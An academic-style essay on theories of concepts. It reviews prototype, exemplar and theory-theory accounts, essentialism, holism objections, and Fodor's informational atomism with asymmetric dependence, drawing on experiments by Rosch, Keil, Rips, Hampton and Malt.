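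This is good evidence that people sometimes use particular memories, but nine items are few enough to memorize, and nobody could memorize every bird. Hampton cites work by Don Homa, and by J. David Smith and Paul Minda, as showing that learners do form prototypes under some conditions. The choice between the models matters less for what BIRD is than for the psychology of learning. Both models base membership on similarity, and both make it hard for people to share concepts, since two people's memories of birds differ at least as much as their lists of typical features.

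### Typical odd numbers

Rosch's results seemed to show that everyday categories have no definitions. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this inference by repeating her experiments with categories that clearly have definitions. They used odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures, alongside sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables. People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. In both kinds of category, they were also faster to confirm that typical examples were members.

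A third experiment ruled out the possibility that these people thought of oddness as a matter of degree. Armstrong and colleagues asked new participants directly whether membership in each category comes in degrees. The participants said that it doesn't for odd numbers, but then rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

These experiments show that typicality ratings and response times are not enough to establish that a concept is a prototype, since by that standard ODD NUMBER would be one. The results don't show that FRUIT has a definition, or that it isn't a prototype. Armstrong and colleagues outlined a theory that would fit their findings, in which a concept has a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for recognizing examples quickly. But they weren't satisfied with this theory either, and argued that lists of features are generally too limited to describe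 concepts.

Hampton accepts that the ratings alone prove little. People asked to rate examples will use whatever differences they can find, which for numbers might be differences in familiarity or simplicity. John is a more typical name for a British man than Tyrone, but presumably not because it is more similar to other names. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found that ratings for ordinary categories also depend on how often people come across an item and how well it serves a purpose. Medin and Atran later reported that outside student populations, fitness for a purpose often matters more than similarity to other members of the category.

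For ordinary categories, Hampton therefore relies on evidence that ties typicality to similarity more directly. If people weight the features of birds differently, someone who rates geese as unusually typical should also rate turkeys that way, because the two have similar features. Hampton and Wenchi Yeh found that, across individuals, typicality ratings of similar pairs such as goose and turkey correlated more strongly than ratings of dissimilar pairs such as goose and pelican. Familiarity with each bird would not obviously predict this. The finding supports similarity as a cause of typicality for birds, but exemplar models also predict it.

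Gary Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, complicates the contrast between well-defined and ordinary categories. He found that some educated adults classify 798 as odd, and that a sizeable minority think 400 is more even than 798. Many people also deny that scalene triangles, whose sides all differ in length, are triangles. People make these mistakes even when they are under no time pressure and can state the rule correctly. So people may use similarity even when they have a definition, which makes Armstrong and colleagues' results less surprising.

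### Disagreement about borderline cases

A better argument for prototypes comes from how people judge category membership. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a particular category, and asked them again in a second session. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, and they gave the same answers both times. For moderately typical items, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their minds between sessions, as much as 25% of the time according to Hampton.

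This result is hard to explain if everyone knows a definition and can apply it. Prototypes alone do not explain it either, because a fixed set of weights and a fixed threshold would give the same answer every time. The theory has to add that the weights or the threshold vary. It then correctly predicts that people will be least consistent about items close to the threshold. Hampton found that a few of the original items were unfamiliar, such as euglena, a single-celled organism that students had to classify as an animal or not. But for most borderline items, typicality ratings predicted how likely people were to include them in the category.

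The philosopher Timothy Williamson explains vagueness differently. He thinks that words like "furniture" have exact but complex boundaries, which speakers know only approximately. People would then disagree about bookends because they don't know the answer, as they might disagree about which of two rivers is longer. Hampton asked people why they had judged some items to be intermediate. The most common reason, at 31%, was that it depends on whether one takes the category broadly or narrowly, and 25% of the reasons were that the person didn't know enough about the item. Hampton concludes that ignorance can't be the whole explanation. But this is weak evidence against Williamson, because people who don't know a word's exact meaning might well believe that it has a broad and a narrow sense.

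People also don't seem to have a stable idea of where the unclear cases begin. If they knew which cases were unclear and guessed only about those, letting them answer "possibly" should make them more consistent. Hampton and Bayo Aina gave one group a choice between "yes" and "no" and another a choice between "definitely yes", "possibly" and "definitely no". A week later, 83% of answers were the same in the first group but only 73% in the second. Part of that difference might reflect the extra option, but merging "possibly" with either of the definite answers raised consistency only to 84%. More than 5% of the answers went from "definitely yes" to "definitely no" or the reverse. Prototype theory explains this well, since nothing in a list of weighted features marks where the unclear cases begin. But, as Hampton allows, the concept could still have an exact boundary in the world while each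 person's knowledge of it takes the form of a prototype.

### Quick sorting and correct application

The weighted sum is supposed both to explain how people decide that something is a fruit and to determine what is a fruit. Almost all the evidence concerns how people decide. Ratings, response times and changes of mind are facts about judgements, and people's judgements can be wrong. Someone who calls 798 odd has made a mistake, even if 798 doesn't look much like a typical even number. If resemblance determined what EVEN NUMBER applies to, calling 798 odd might not be a mistake.

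FRUIT has no such simple rule, but it raises a similar problem. Hampton and Lara Olufon asked people to rank the features of several categories by importance twice, a week apart. A person's two rankings typically correlated at 0.77, so the weights apparently change. If a person's own weights determined the extension of her concept, olives could fall under FRUIT one week and not the next, without any change in olives. Two people who argued about whether olives are fruit might both be right, because each would be talking about what her own prototype covers.

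A supporter of prototype theory could appeal to the whole community instead. Hampton, in *Concepts in Human Adults*, suggests that a group of speakers' concept CAT corresponds to the information that most of them share. An individual could then be mistaken by departing from the group. But it would still be hard to explain how most people could be mistaken, as they presumably were when they thought whales were fish.

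The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a concept's prototype might explain typicality while having nothing to do with what the concept refers to. Fodor agreed that people have prototypes but denied that concepts are prototypes, mainly because he thought prototypes don't combine as concepts must. On either view, something other than typical features has to make olives fruit and whales mammals. People seem to assume this when they have time to think, since even children say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog.

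## Concepts as parts of theories

Prototype and exemplar models both calculate similarity from a set of features, so someone has to choose the features first. In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity explains little without a way to determine which features count. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 10,001 kilograms, and both lack good hearing. The list of such features is endless, so counting shared features would not show that a plum is more like a peach than like a lawnmower. People ignore nearly all of these features, and Murphy and Medin thought that people's beliefs about how the world works determine which ones they ignore.

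Those beliefs also affect how we sort things into categories. A man who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed at a party is probably drunk, though hardly anyone would list jumping into pools as a typical feature of drunk people. We call him drunk because that would explain what he did. Explanation may also make some categories seem natural. Otters have a common ancestry that explains how they look and behave, but nothing comparable unites the things within 100 feet of the Eiffel Tower.

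The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* describes experiments that support this. People learned an invented category more easily when its features fitted together, as with a vehicle made in Norway that is heavily insulated, has treads and drives on glaciers. In another experiment, people learned about an item in which one cause produced two effects. Most then grouped it with an item that had the same cause but neither effect, rather than one with both effects but a different cause. Because the experimenters had told them what caused what, the result shows that people can use causal beliefs in sorting, but not how often they do.

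Medin later defended similarity. In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), he, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner argued that the process of comparing two things systematically determines the respects in which people compare them. Hampton (2000), in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, adds that biologists may have moved whales from fish to mammals by similarity. Given everything biologists know about whales, including how they breathe and suckle their young, whales resemble mammals far more than fish. But this comparison has to leave out the endless trivial features that whales share with fish, so it still needs an answer to Murphy and Medin's question of which features count.

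### Two versions of the theory theory

The theory theory ties concepts to bodies of causal and explanatory beliefs, but not every collection of beliefs counts as a theory. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff held that a theory must explain what people observe by causes that are often unobservable, make predictions about new kinds of case, and change as scientific theories do. People first dismiss evidence against the theory as noise, then patch it, and finally replace it when it has too many patches.

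Supporters of the theory theory have meant two things by it. The psychologist Frank Keil held that most concepts are partial theories. On this version, BIRD contains beliefs about why birds have wings and where they come from. The psychologist Susan Carey thought a concept was more like a term in a theory, such as "electron". On her version, BIRD could be a single symbol that gets its content from its place in a person's beliefs about living things.

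Keil's version is hard to reconcile with the idea that concepts are parts of thoughts. The belief that birds fly contains BIRD, so BIRD can't itself consist of such beliefs. A supporter could answer that a concept is a causal model, a set of features joined by arrows that show what causes what. In a model of birds, for example, arrows run from wings and feathers to flight. The concept's parts would then be features and links, not beliefs. Carey's version doesn't have this difficulty.

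A much weaker claim is that people have theories and that their concepts occur in them. Almost everyone accepts this, including Fodor, because it allows BIRD to have its content independently of any theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the experiments generally don't distinguish between the two versions. They don't obviously rule out the weaker claim, since a person can use a theory of birds to decide what is a bird even if the theory isn't part of BIRD.

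### Altered animals and altered objects

Keil's experiments in the 1980s are the best-known evidence that people don't classify things by appearance alone. In one series, he described an animal that looked and behaved like a horse. In the story, scientists then discovered that it had the insides of a cow, had cow parents and gave birth to cows. Five-year-olds thought it was a horse. Seven-year-olds were more likely to call it a cow, and adults were nearly certain it was one.

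In a second series, someone deliberately changed the animal. A raccoon, for example, got black fur with a white stripe and an operation that made it smell like a skunk. Five-year-olds said it had become a skunk, seven-year-olds were more reluctant to say so, and nine-year-olds were nearly sure it was still a raccoon. Keil also told stories about altered artefacts, such as a tyre. According to JoVE, a publisher of videos that teach experimental methods, children readily accept that an altered artefact has become a different kind of thing. Theory theorists explain the contrast by saying that children believe an animal's parentage and insides make it what it is, while an artefact is whatever people make it for or use it as.

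A simple prototype theory has trouble explaining why the nine-year-olds judged the altered animal to be still a raccoon, because it has far more of a skunk's typical features than a raccoon's. A prototype theorist could add parentage to the list of features and give it a very large weight, but would then need to explain why parentage matters so much for raccoons and so little for tyres.

Even the five-year-olds did not think that a costume turns one animal into another, and children of every age refused to accept that an animal could become a plant. These results count against Keil's original interpretation that the five-year-olds sorted by appearance alone. Other studies suggest that children rely on hidden properties earlier than Keil's stories indicate. The psychologists Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman found that four- and five-year-olds thought an animal without its insides would no longer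 be the same kind of thing, while losing its outside made little difference. *To Be or Not to Be* (2026), an article on how children classify foods and other things, puts the shift towards internal properties at about age four. Keil's youngest children may therefore have had a biological theory, but one in which surgery and implanted scent glands could change what an animal is.

### Pizzas, coins and a bird that becomes an insect

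In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips tried to show that adults, too, can judge a thing more similar to one category and still put it in another. Thibaut and Dupont (1997), in *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments*, describe his best-known case. People estimated the diameter of a US quarter at about 1 inch and that of the smallest pizza at about 5 inches. Rips then asked them about a round object 3 inches across, halfway between the two. He used several such pairs, each with one category of fixed size and one of variable size. Of the people asked what the object was, 63% chose the variable category, such as pizza, while 69% of those asked which category it was more similar to chose the fixed one, such as quarter. The obvious explanation is that people know a mint makes quarters to a set size, whereas a cook can make a pizza of any size.

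Edward Smith and Steven Sloman partly replicated the result in 1994. Again 67% put the object in the variable category, but judgements of similarity split evenly. When they described the object as silver-coloured as well, 77% put it in the fixed category and 74% found it more similar to that category. Adding one feature typical of quarters led most people to disregard the fact that no quarter is 3 inches wide.

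Hampton thinks that prototype theory can explain even Rips's original result. Someone who has seen many quarters and pizzas will have noticed that quarters hardly vary in size, and could store this as part of the prototype. A difference of 2 inches would then count heavily against an object being a quarter but only lightly against it being a pizza. He cites an experiment by Lisbeth Fried and Keith Holyoak in which people learned to tell apart the work of two invented abstract painters, one of whom produced more varied designs. People tended to attribute designs halfway between the two styles to the painter with the more varied work, though they had no theory about why it varied.

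Thibaut and Dupont found a clearer split between judgements of category and similarity, also without any theory. They taught 22 students to sort unfamiliar shapes into two categories. The arrangement of four "legs" always distinguished the categories. Each category also had a typical top, which was more striking but not always present. The students then saw shapes that combined the legs of one category with the top of the other. Among the 11 students who had never seen such a mixture during training, 10 consistently put the shapes in the category that matched their legs but judged them more similar to the category that matched their tops. Thibaut and Dupont conclude that people use the same process for both judgements but sometimes apply it to different features. The students had learned from feedback which feature to trust, so choosing the features need not require a theory.

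Rips's other case is harder to explain in this way. A bird-like creature is exposed to toxic waste and comes to look like an insect, though its offspring are normal birds. People rated the changed creature more similar to an insect but slightly more likely to be a bird. Hampton, Estes and Simmons describe a second story in *Metamorphosis*, in which bird-like "sorps" naturally mature into insect-like "doons". People rated a young sorp more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. The stories differed in the cause of the change, so beliefs about causes appear to have affected what people thought the creature was.

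Hampton and Zachary Estes suspected the procedure had produced the split. Rips had asked about similarity, typicality and membership together under each story, and people who see three questions tend to assume they call for different answers. When Hampton and Estes asked each person only one question, the split disappeared. Most people said the bird had become an insect, even though its young were birds. When they asked about typicality and membership together, the split returned, with answers about membership close to 50%. These adults were more willing than Keil's nine-year-olds to classify an animal by its appearance. Hampton suggests that people have no settled way to classify creatures in worlds where one kind can turn into another, which weakens the case for both theories and prototypes.

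### Essences and water

Many theory theorists explain Keil's results by psychological essentialism, the view that people take the members of a category to share a hidden property that makes them what they are and causes their visible features. People need not know what the property is. Someone may think that something inside tigers makes them tigers and leave it to biologists to find out what. Psychologists call this an essence placeholder. People can be wrong that such a property exists. *childhood essentialism* (2025) gives the example of treating the Indian caste system as natural and unchangeable when it is a social arrangement with a long history.

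There is evidence of such beliefs in very young children. Experimenters showed them a leaf, an insect that looked like the leaf and a small black insect, and called both insects "bugs". They then told the children a new fact about either the leaf or the leaf-like insect. By the age of two and a half, children extended new facts to things with the same name rather than to things that looked alike. The effect was stronger for living things than for artefacts.

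Water is a good test for adults, because educated people think they know its essence. If essentialism explains how people use the word, they should call a liquid "water" when they believe it is H2O, or mostly H2O. Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, asked students how much H2O they thought was in various liquids, some of which people call water. Neither the presence nor the proportion of H2O predicted well which liquids people call water. The students thought tea was 91% H2O and salt water only 83%, although salt water is water and tea presumably isn't. Malt concluded from four experiments with 159 students that beliefs about essences don't fully explain what people count as water. Source, use and location might also matter.

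Several researchers have defended essentialism against these results. One possible defence is that people call tea "tea" because that word is more informative, not because they think the liquid has stopped being water. That might explain why they say "tea", but it would also mean that the proportion of H2O doesn't determine how people use the word "water".

In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested the question more directly with a thought experiment from Hilary Putnam. On a distant planet called Twin Earth, a liquid looks, tastes and behaves like water but has a different chemical structure. Philosophers have usually said that it isn't water. Tobia and colleagues asked people about this liquid or about similar cases involving gold and tigers, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. For water, only 25% said the liquid was not water, and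 21% said it was. The other 54% chose a statement that it is water in one sense but not truly water at all in another. When the liquid also looked different from water, 81% said simply that it was not water.

When other participants rated the two halves of the double answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement was slightly above the midpoint for both (4.73 and 4.39), which suggests that the double answer did not appeal to people merely as a compromise. Tobia and colleagues infer that people have two criteria for such categories, one based on hidden causes and one on appearance. If so, a theory is at most half of what guides people when they classify water. These results don't settle whether a theory fixes what "water" refers to, since people could be unsure or mistaken about that.

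### Do children's concepts change?

If concepts get their content from theories, children whose theories differ enough from those of adults should have different concepts. Carey argued in 1985 that this happens in biology between about ages four and ten. The youngest children she studied understood eating and breathing mainly as things people do, and explained them by what people want or by social convention. They were reluctant to say that other living things eat or breathe. When she told four-year-olds that people have a spleen, they inferred that dogs and bees have one too, but they rarely made the inference from dogs or bees to people. By age ten, children no longer treated people as special in this way.

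The similarity formulas in exemplar models don't explain the difference, because they make a person exactly as similar to a dog as a dog is to a person. To explain it, Carey proposed that young children understand living things through a theory of human behaviour, from which a theory of biology later develops. But the children may have known more about people than about other animals. If so, they could still have shared the adult concept ANIMAL and only lacked information about animals.

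Theory theorists borrowed an idea from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, to distinguish gaining a new concept from just gaining more information. Kuhn held that after a scientific revolution, people may be unable to express the old theory's claims in the terms of the new one. For example, physicists before Einstein spoke of "mass", while later physicists distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass, neither of which is quite the same as the earlier concept.

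Carey's best example from childhood has the same form. Adults distinguish weight from density, so they can say that a large log weighs more than a steel nail but is less dense. Young children seem to have a single notion of heaviness that combines parts of both. Many of them also say that a tiny piece of polystyrene weighs nothing, which makes sense if by weight they mean how heavy something feels. No adult concept matches the children's notion, because they use it to draw some inferences that are right only for weight and others that are right only for density. Children also come to distinguish air from nothing as they develop a theory of matter.

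Some psychologists object that most such changes add to concepts children already have. They think infants have core knowledge, meaning early systems for representing things such as objects and agents, which later learning enriches but doesn't replace. The two sides interpret infants' searches for hidden objects differently. Six-month-olds don't search for an object hidden behind a screen, and until about twelve months infants often look where an object first disappeared instead of where it last disappeared. Gopnik and Meltzoff took this to show that infants test and then abandon a false theory of objects. But, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, infants' perception relies on assumptions about objects during the first year, so a failure to search may not mean that they lack the concept of an object.

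The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers many of the central examples of conceptual change doubtful for this reason, but finds the change in children's understanding of matter plausible. This seems fair. It also means that theory theorists can't use child development to show that concepts in general depend on theories, because in most areas children may keep the same concepts while their theories improve.

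### If theories differ, who shares a concept?

The theory theory's most serious problem is holism, the view that a concept's content depends on all, or nearly all, of a person's other beliefs or concepts. Fodor and Ernest Lepore developed the objection in *Holism* (1992). Applied to the theory theory, it runs as follows:

1. A concept's place in a person's theory fixes its content.
2. Any difference between two theories gives the concepts in them different places.
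3. No two people have exactly the same theory, and each person's theory changes over time.
4. So almost no two people share a concept, and nobody keeps one for long.

The third premise is hard to deny. The first is Carey's version of the theory theory, and Keil's version implies something similar, because a concept that is a theory changes when the theory does. The second comes from assuming that the whole theory matters. Murphy and Medin encouraged this assumption by writing that an account of a concept must include "all of the relations involving that concept", though they were discussing how people use concepts and may not have meant to say what fixes their content.

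The conclusion would be bad for psychology, which needs generalisations about people who share concepts. It would also undermine the theory theory's own account of learning. Suppose someone who believes that living things contain a vital force gives up that belief after studying chemistry. To reject it, she must be able to think what she used to believe. If her concept LIFE changed along with her theory, she can no longer think it, and it is unclear how the evidence could have given her a reason to change her mind.

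Some theory theorists accept part of the conclusion. Gopnik and Meltzoff think it plausible that adults can't fully understand young children's thoughts. This is tolerable if it is limited to a few deep changes in childhood. But the second premise also applies to small changes, so it implies that an adult who learns one new fact about sparrows loses her old concept BIRD.

A more popular reply, from Harman, is that similar concepts are enough. Fodor and Lepore asked what makes them similar. Suppose two people share 80 out of 100 beliefs about birds, including the belief that birds have feathers. They can share that belief only if they share the concept FEATHER, but their theories of feathers differ too. If their FEATHER concepts are also merely similar, that similarity needs explaining as well. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed treating concepts as positions in a space, so that similar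 concepts would be close together. Fodor and Lepore answered that positions in two people's spaces can be compared only if the spaces have the same dimensions, and asked what makes a dimension the same for both people. The argument shows that a measure of similarity has to start from something other than a person's theory, though it does not show that similarity of content is impossible.

Another reply rejects the second premise by treating a few beliefs as the core of a concept. Two people could then share BIRD by agreeing on its core, even if they disagreed about everything else. Fodor and Lepore objected that this brings back the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which they thought Quine had discredited. Carey offers a way to look for the core by experiment. She argues that some beliefs arrive together in development and account for many of the inferences children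 then draw. For division, the key belief is that repeatedly dividing a quantity never reduces it to nothing. Its role in those inferences is a reason to treat the belief as important to a child's understanding, but it is less clear that the belief fixes what the concept is about. No one has identified a comparable core for BIRD.

Carey's main answer to holism is to divide content into conceptual role, which changes as a theory changes, and reference, which can stay the same. A child and a biologist may reason very differently about birds, but they can still disagree about them because both are thinking about birds. Fodor and Lepore asked what connects role and reference. If the two are independent, a thought could have the conceptual role of "four is a prime number" and yet be true only if water is wet. A supporter of this division could reply that role and reference are causally connected,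 since people's beliefs about birds help them recognise birds. But she would still have to explain how the reference of BIRD stays the same while those beliefs change.

The same question arises for essence placeholders. If people believe only that birds have some hidden nature, their belief doesn't specify what that nature is, and a child who thinks the same about bats has an equally empty placeholder. Something outside the theory must connect one concept to birds and the other to bats. Fodor thought that once a theorist had explained that connection, BIRD would need no other source of content.

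## Fodor's informational atomism

Fodor's theory of concepts combines two claims, and someone could accept either without the other. Atomism is the claim that lexical concepts have no meaningful parts. BIRD does not contain FEATHERS, just as the word "bird" does not contain a word for feathers. Informational semantics is the claim that BIRD is about birds because a lawlike connection holds between birds and that symbol's occurring in the mind. Carey's version of the theory theory is compatible with atomism but not with informational semantics, because on her view BIRD could be a single symbol that gets its content from a person's beliefs. Conversely, a supporter of definitions could say that only primitive concepts get their content directly from the world. In *How to Acquire a Concept*, Margolis (1998) points out that supporters of definitions and prototypes rarely explain what gives their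 primitives content.

"Information" has a technical sense here. The number of rings in a tree stump carries information about the tree's age because the two reliably go together. In the same sense, BIRD carries information about birds if birds reliably cause it to occur. The laws Fodor had in mind allow exceptions, as the generalisations of geology do, so BIRD can carry information about birds even though a bird in a sleeping man's garden causes no thought of birds.

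Fodor concluded that having one concept never requires having any other. Margolis compares a concept to a file that holds everything a person believes about, say, cats. Most theories imply that the file is labelled "cat" because of what is in it, but on Fodor's theory the label depends on how the file is related to cats. An ornithologist's file on birds may hold thousands of facts and a child's only six, and both use those facts to recognise birds and predict what they will do. Atomists accept this and deny only that any of this knowledge makes the concept what it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* quotes his example of the philosopher George Berkeley, who thought that chairs are mental. Fodor asked which concept we should say Berkeley lacked, MENTAL or CHAIR. The natural answer is neither, since Berkeley had both concepts and a very strange theory about chairs.

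### Ignorance and error

Two arguments from the 1970s suggest that people can think about things they know little about, or are wrong about. In one of them, the philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that many people believe only one thing about Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had done the work, and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript and taken the credit. If the name "Gödel" referred to whoever fits people's beliefs, these people would be talking about Schmidt when they used it. Kripke thought it obvious that they would be talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

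Nothing Putnam knew about elms and beeches would have let him tell them apart, yet his word "elm" applied to elms and not to beeches. He concluded that speakers divide the labour of knowing what words apply to, so that most people can rely on a few experts. The example is awkward for anyone who identifies the concept ELM with a prototype or a theory in one person's head, because Putnam's prototypes of elms and beeches would have been the same.

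Fodor accepted the example but thought it was misleading to describe it as "deferring" to experts. In a passage that Margolis quotes, Fodor insists that he can tell elms from beeches by asking a botanist, just as he can tell acids from bases by using litmus paper. In both cases he arranges for something he can easily observe to depend on something he can't. If this is right, a person who knows almost nothing about elms can still have a symbol that responds reliably to them.

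These arguments give Fodor only partial support. Kripke and Putnam were writing about words. A person can decide to use a word as the experts do, but it isn't clear that anyone has such a policy about mental symbols. Kripke's case does suggest, as Fodor claims, that beliefs about Gödel don't determine whom GÖDEL refers to. But it doesn't fit Fodor's view that a law determines reference, because laws connect properties, not individuals. Kripke suggested that the name refers to Gödel through a chain of speakers leading back to when he was named.

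### When a horse looks like a cow

On the simplest informational theory, a concept is about whatever reliably causes it. Suppose that cows reliably make a farmer think COW, and so do horses on dark nights. The theory then implies that COW means "cow or horse on a dark night", so the farmer is right when he sees a horse on a dark night and thinks COW. The same reasoning applies to any reliable mistake, so the theory makes reliable mistakes impossible. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the unwanted content has the form "A or B".

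A similar problem arises when nobody has made a mistake. Thinking about milk may reliably make the farmer think about cows, but COW doesn't mean "cow or thought of milk". Fodor used "robustness" to mean that a symbol keeps its meaning whatever causes it on a given occasion. He wanted one solution to both problems.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reviews several other proposals. One counts only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light. This excludes a horse seen on a dark night, but thoughts of milk cause COW in good light too. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a symbol acquires its meaning during a training period, and that anything else that causes it later does so by mistake. Fodor objected that a horse on a dark night would have caused COW during training too, if the learner had met one, so the learner might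 just as well have learned a symbol for cows or horses on dark nights. Adding that the teacher meant cows doesn't help, because what the teacher meant would then need explaining. Other philosophers appeal to evolution. Rabbits whose neurons fire at the sight of dogs survive longer, so the function of those neurons might be to register dogs. But the same neurons fire at things that merely look like dogs, and it is hard to say why natural selection favoured a response to dogs and not to their lookalikes.

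Fodor's solution, which he developed in the late 1980s, starts from the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses, while correct uses don't depend on mistakes. He called this asymmetric dependence. Applied to COW, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version says that the symbol means *cow* if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that cows cause COW.
2. If things that aren't cows also cause COW, they do so only because cows do, and cows don't cause COW only because those other things do.
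3. This dependence holds at a given time, and is not a matter of which connection came first.

In the farmer's case, cows cause COW, so the symbol meets condition 1. Horses on dark nights cause it only because they look like cows. If cows no longer made the farmer think COW, a horse he mistook for a cow wouldn't either. But if he bought a better torch and stopped confusing the animals, cows would still make him think COW. So the connection with horses depends on the connection with cows and not the reverse, as condition 2 requires. The same test works for thoughts of milk, which lead to COW only because the farmer associates milk with cows. Condition 3 deals with unusual ways of learning a concept. A child might learn COW from a picture book, so that real cows cause COW only because pictures did first. That history shouldn't make COW mean *picture of a cow*, and it doesn't if the child would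 now recognise cows without the pictures.

### Does the dependence hold?

Putnam doubted that the dependence runs in only one direction. In *A Theory of Reference*, one of his Gifford Lectures, he asks what would have to be different for pictures of cats not to make people say "cat". Most likely, people would have no idea what cats look like, and then cats wouldn't make them say "cat" either. Putnam allows that Fodor could answer this by requiring only that cats sometimes cause the word, since a few biologists would still recognise them. He thinks "soldier" is harder. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier", and presumably will as long as the word keeps its meaning. If pretenders stopped causing the word, it would probably be because its meaning had changed, and then real soldiers would stop causing it too. Fodor could ask us to imagine people who always see through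 the pretence, but such people would be very unlike us.

It is also unclear how we are supposed to imagine that cats don't cause "cat". The easiest way is to suppose that "cat" means something else. Putnam objects that this begs the question, because Fodor wanted to explain reference without assuming it.

Other objections concern causes inside the body. An electrode in the right place could presumably produce the brain event that is the farmer's COW, even if cows never did. If so, condition 2 fails for COW and for nearly every other symbol. Patterns of light on the retina raise a different problem. If only one such pattern led from cows to COW, cows would cause COW only because the pattern did, while the pattern would still cause COW if cows changed their appearance. Fodor's conditions would then imply that COW means the pattern. In fact, many sights and sounds lead from cows to COW, so the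 connection between cows and COW doesn't depend on any one of them. But each sight or sound could also go on causing COW if cows stopped producing it. There is then no connection on which all the others depend, so the conditions give COW no meaning.

Fodor's theory also has trouble with things that nobody can tell apart. If the liquid on Twin Earth caused WATER exactly as water does, neither connection would depend on the other in the way Fodor needs. By 1994 he had decided to ignore such cases, on the grounds that chemistry allows nothing so much like water except water. That answer doesn't work for jade, because both minerals called jade, jadeite and nephrite, exist, and for a long time nobody could distinguish them. Margolis thinks the theory gives the right result here, since JADE applies to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that JADE doesn't meet Fodor's conditions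 for meaning *jade* either. Breaking the connection with either mineral would also break the connection with jade, so the dependence is still symmetric.

Even where the dependence does hold, something has to explain why horses cause a certain event in the farmer's brain only because cows do. Fodor can't give the obvious explanation, that the event means *cow* and the farmer mistakes horses for cows, because the dependence is supposed to explain the meaning. He could reply that he needs only the fact of the dependence and that psychologists can explain it by how cows and horses look. That reply is reasonable for horses, but it doesn't help with the electrode. Margolis considers the theory the most developed and most plausible version of atomism, though he doesn't think it is entirely correct. An atomist could also replace the theory, since atomism requires some connection between BIRD and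 birds but not this particular one.

### Having a concept and being able to use it

Asymmetric dependence is meant to explain what a symbol means. A separate question is what it takes for a person to have a concept. Psychologists often test for a concept by seeing whether someone can sort the things it applies to from other things. Many philosophers would add, or substitute, the ability to draw certain inferences. In *Having Concepts* (2004), Fodor rejects both answers. To have DOG, he says, is just to be able to think about dogs "as such", that is, as dogs. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, a person who can think about them only as Granny's favourite animals does not have DOG.

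He gives three arguments against defining concepts by abilities. One repeats the dilemma between holism and truths of meaning, and another appeals to the way concepts combine. The new argument is that such definitions are circular. Suppose that all dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone who has BARKER but not DOG could then sort dogs from other animals perfectly. We might try to exclude her by asking how she would sort a silent dog or a barking cat, but this doesn't always help. Every possible triangle is a closed figure with three sides, and every such figure is a triangle, yet Fodor thinks a person could have TRIANGLE without having TRILATERAL. The argument about sorting then runs as follows:

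1. Sorting shows that a person has TRIANGLE only if she sorts by that concept, and not by another that applies to the same things.
2. No pattern of sorting, actual or possible, distinguishes sorting by TRIANGLE from sorting by TRILATERAL.
3. So the relevant ability has to be the ability to sort things as triangles.
4. Only someone who already has TRIANGLE can do that.

It follows that the ability to sort triangles can't be what having TRIANGLE consists in.

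On inference, Fodor took what seemed his opponents' best case, the concept AND. Christopher Peacocke proposed that a person has this concept if she finds three steps compelling because of their form: from "p and q" to p, from "p and q" to q, and from p and q separately to "p and q". Fodor replied that a person might accept these steps by reflex, or because of a rare disease he called "conjunctivitis". To show that she has AND, she must accept them because she sees that they are valid. But to see this she must understand the premises, one of which contains AND, so the account is circular. Appealing to form doesn't remove the circularity. If Peacocke meant logical form, a person could recognise it only by recognising "and" as a sign of conjunction. If he meant grammatical form, that doesn't make an inference valid, since "p or q" has the same grammar and doesn't imply p.

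The argument about sorting seems right as far as it goes, but the one about inference is weaker. Fodor's own model of reasoning includes machines that get from "P and Q" to Q without understanding either. If such steps are the basis of human reasoning, a defender of Peacocke could say that they help to make a symbol mean *and*, and that understanding "and" is having a symbol that works this way. The person wouldn't need to recognise the form of the inference, as long as the form caused her to make it. Fodor would answer that a reflex could also cause her to make it. But a reflex confined to a few sentences is very different from a process that governs all of someone's thoughts with that form.

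AND is also a poor example for informational semantics, because the world contains no ands to cause the symbol. Fodor accepted that rules of inference can specify what "and" means. He denied only that they explain what it is to understand the word. He also acknowledged that he hadn't shown his own view to be true, only that the alternatives had problems.

### Two concepts of one thing

TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL are a problem for Fodor too. Any law that connects triangles with a symbol also seems to connect closed three-sided figures with it, so a connection to the world can't distinguish the two concepts any better than sorting can. Philosophers call such cases Frege cases. Other examples are the names "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair", and HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS, two concepts of the planet Venus. If content is only reference, someone who thinks that Hesperus is beautiful and Phosphorus is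 not seems to believe and deny the same thing.

Fodor answered that two concepts can differ as symbols even if they have the same content. THE MORNING STAR and THE EVENING STAR refer to the same planet, but only THE MORNING STAR contains MORNING, so nobody can have that concept without having MORNING. TRILATERAL presumably contains SIDE in the same way. HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS have no parts to distinguish them, so they must differ in form, roughly as two words differ in spelling. John can then believe something about Venus using one symbol and deny it using the other, without noticing.

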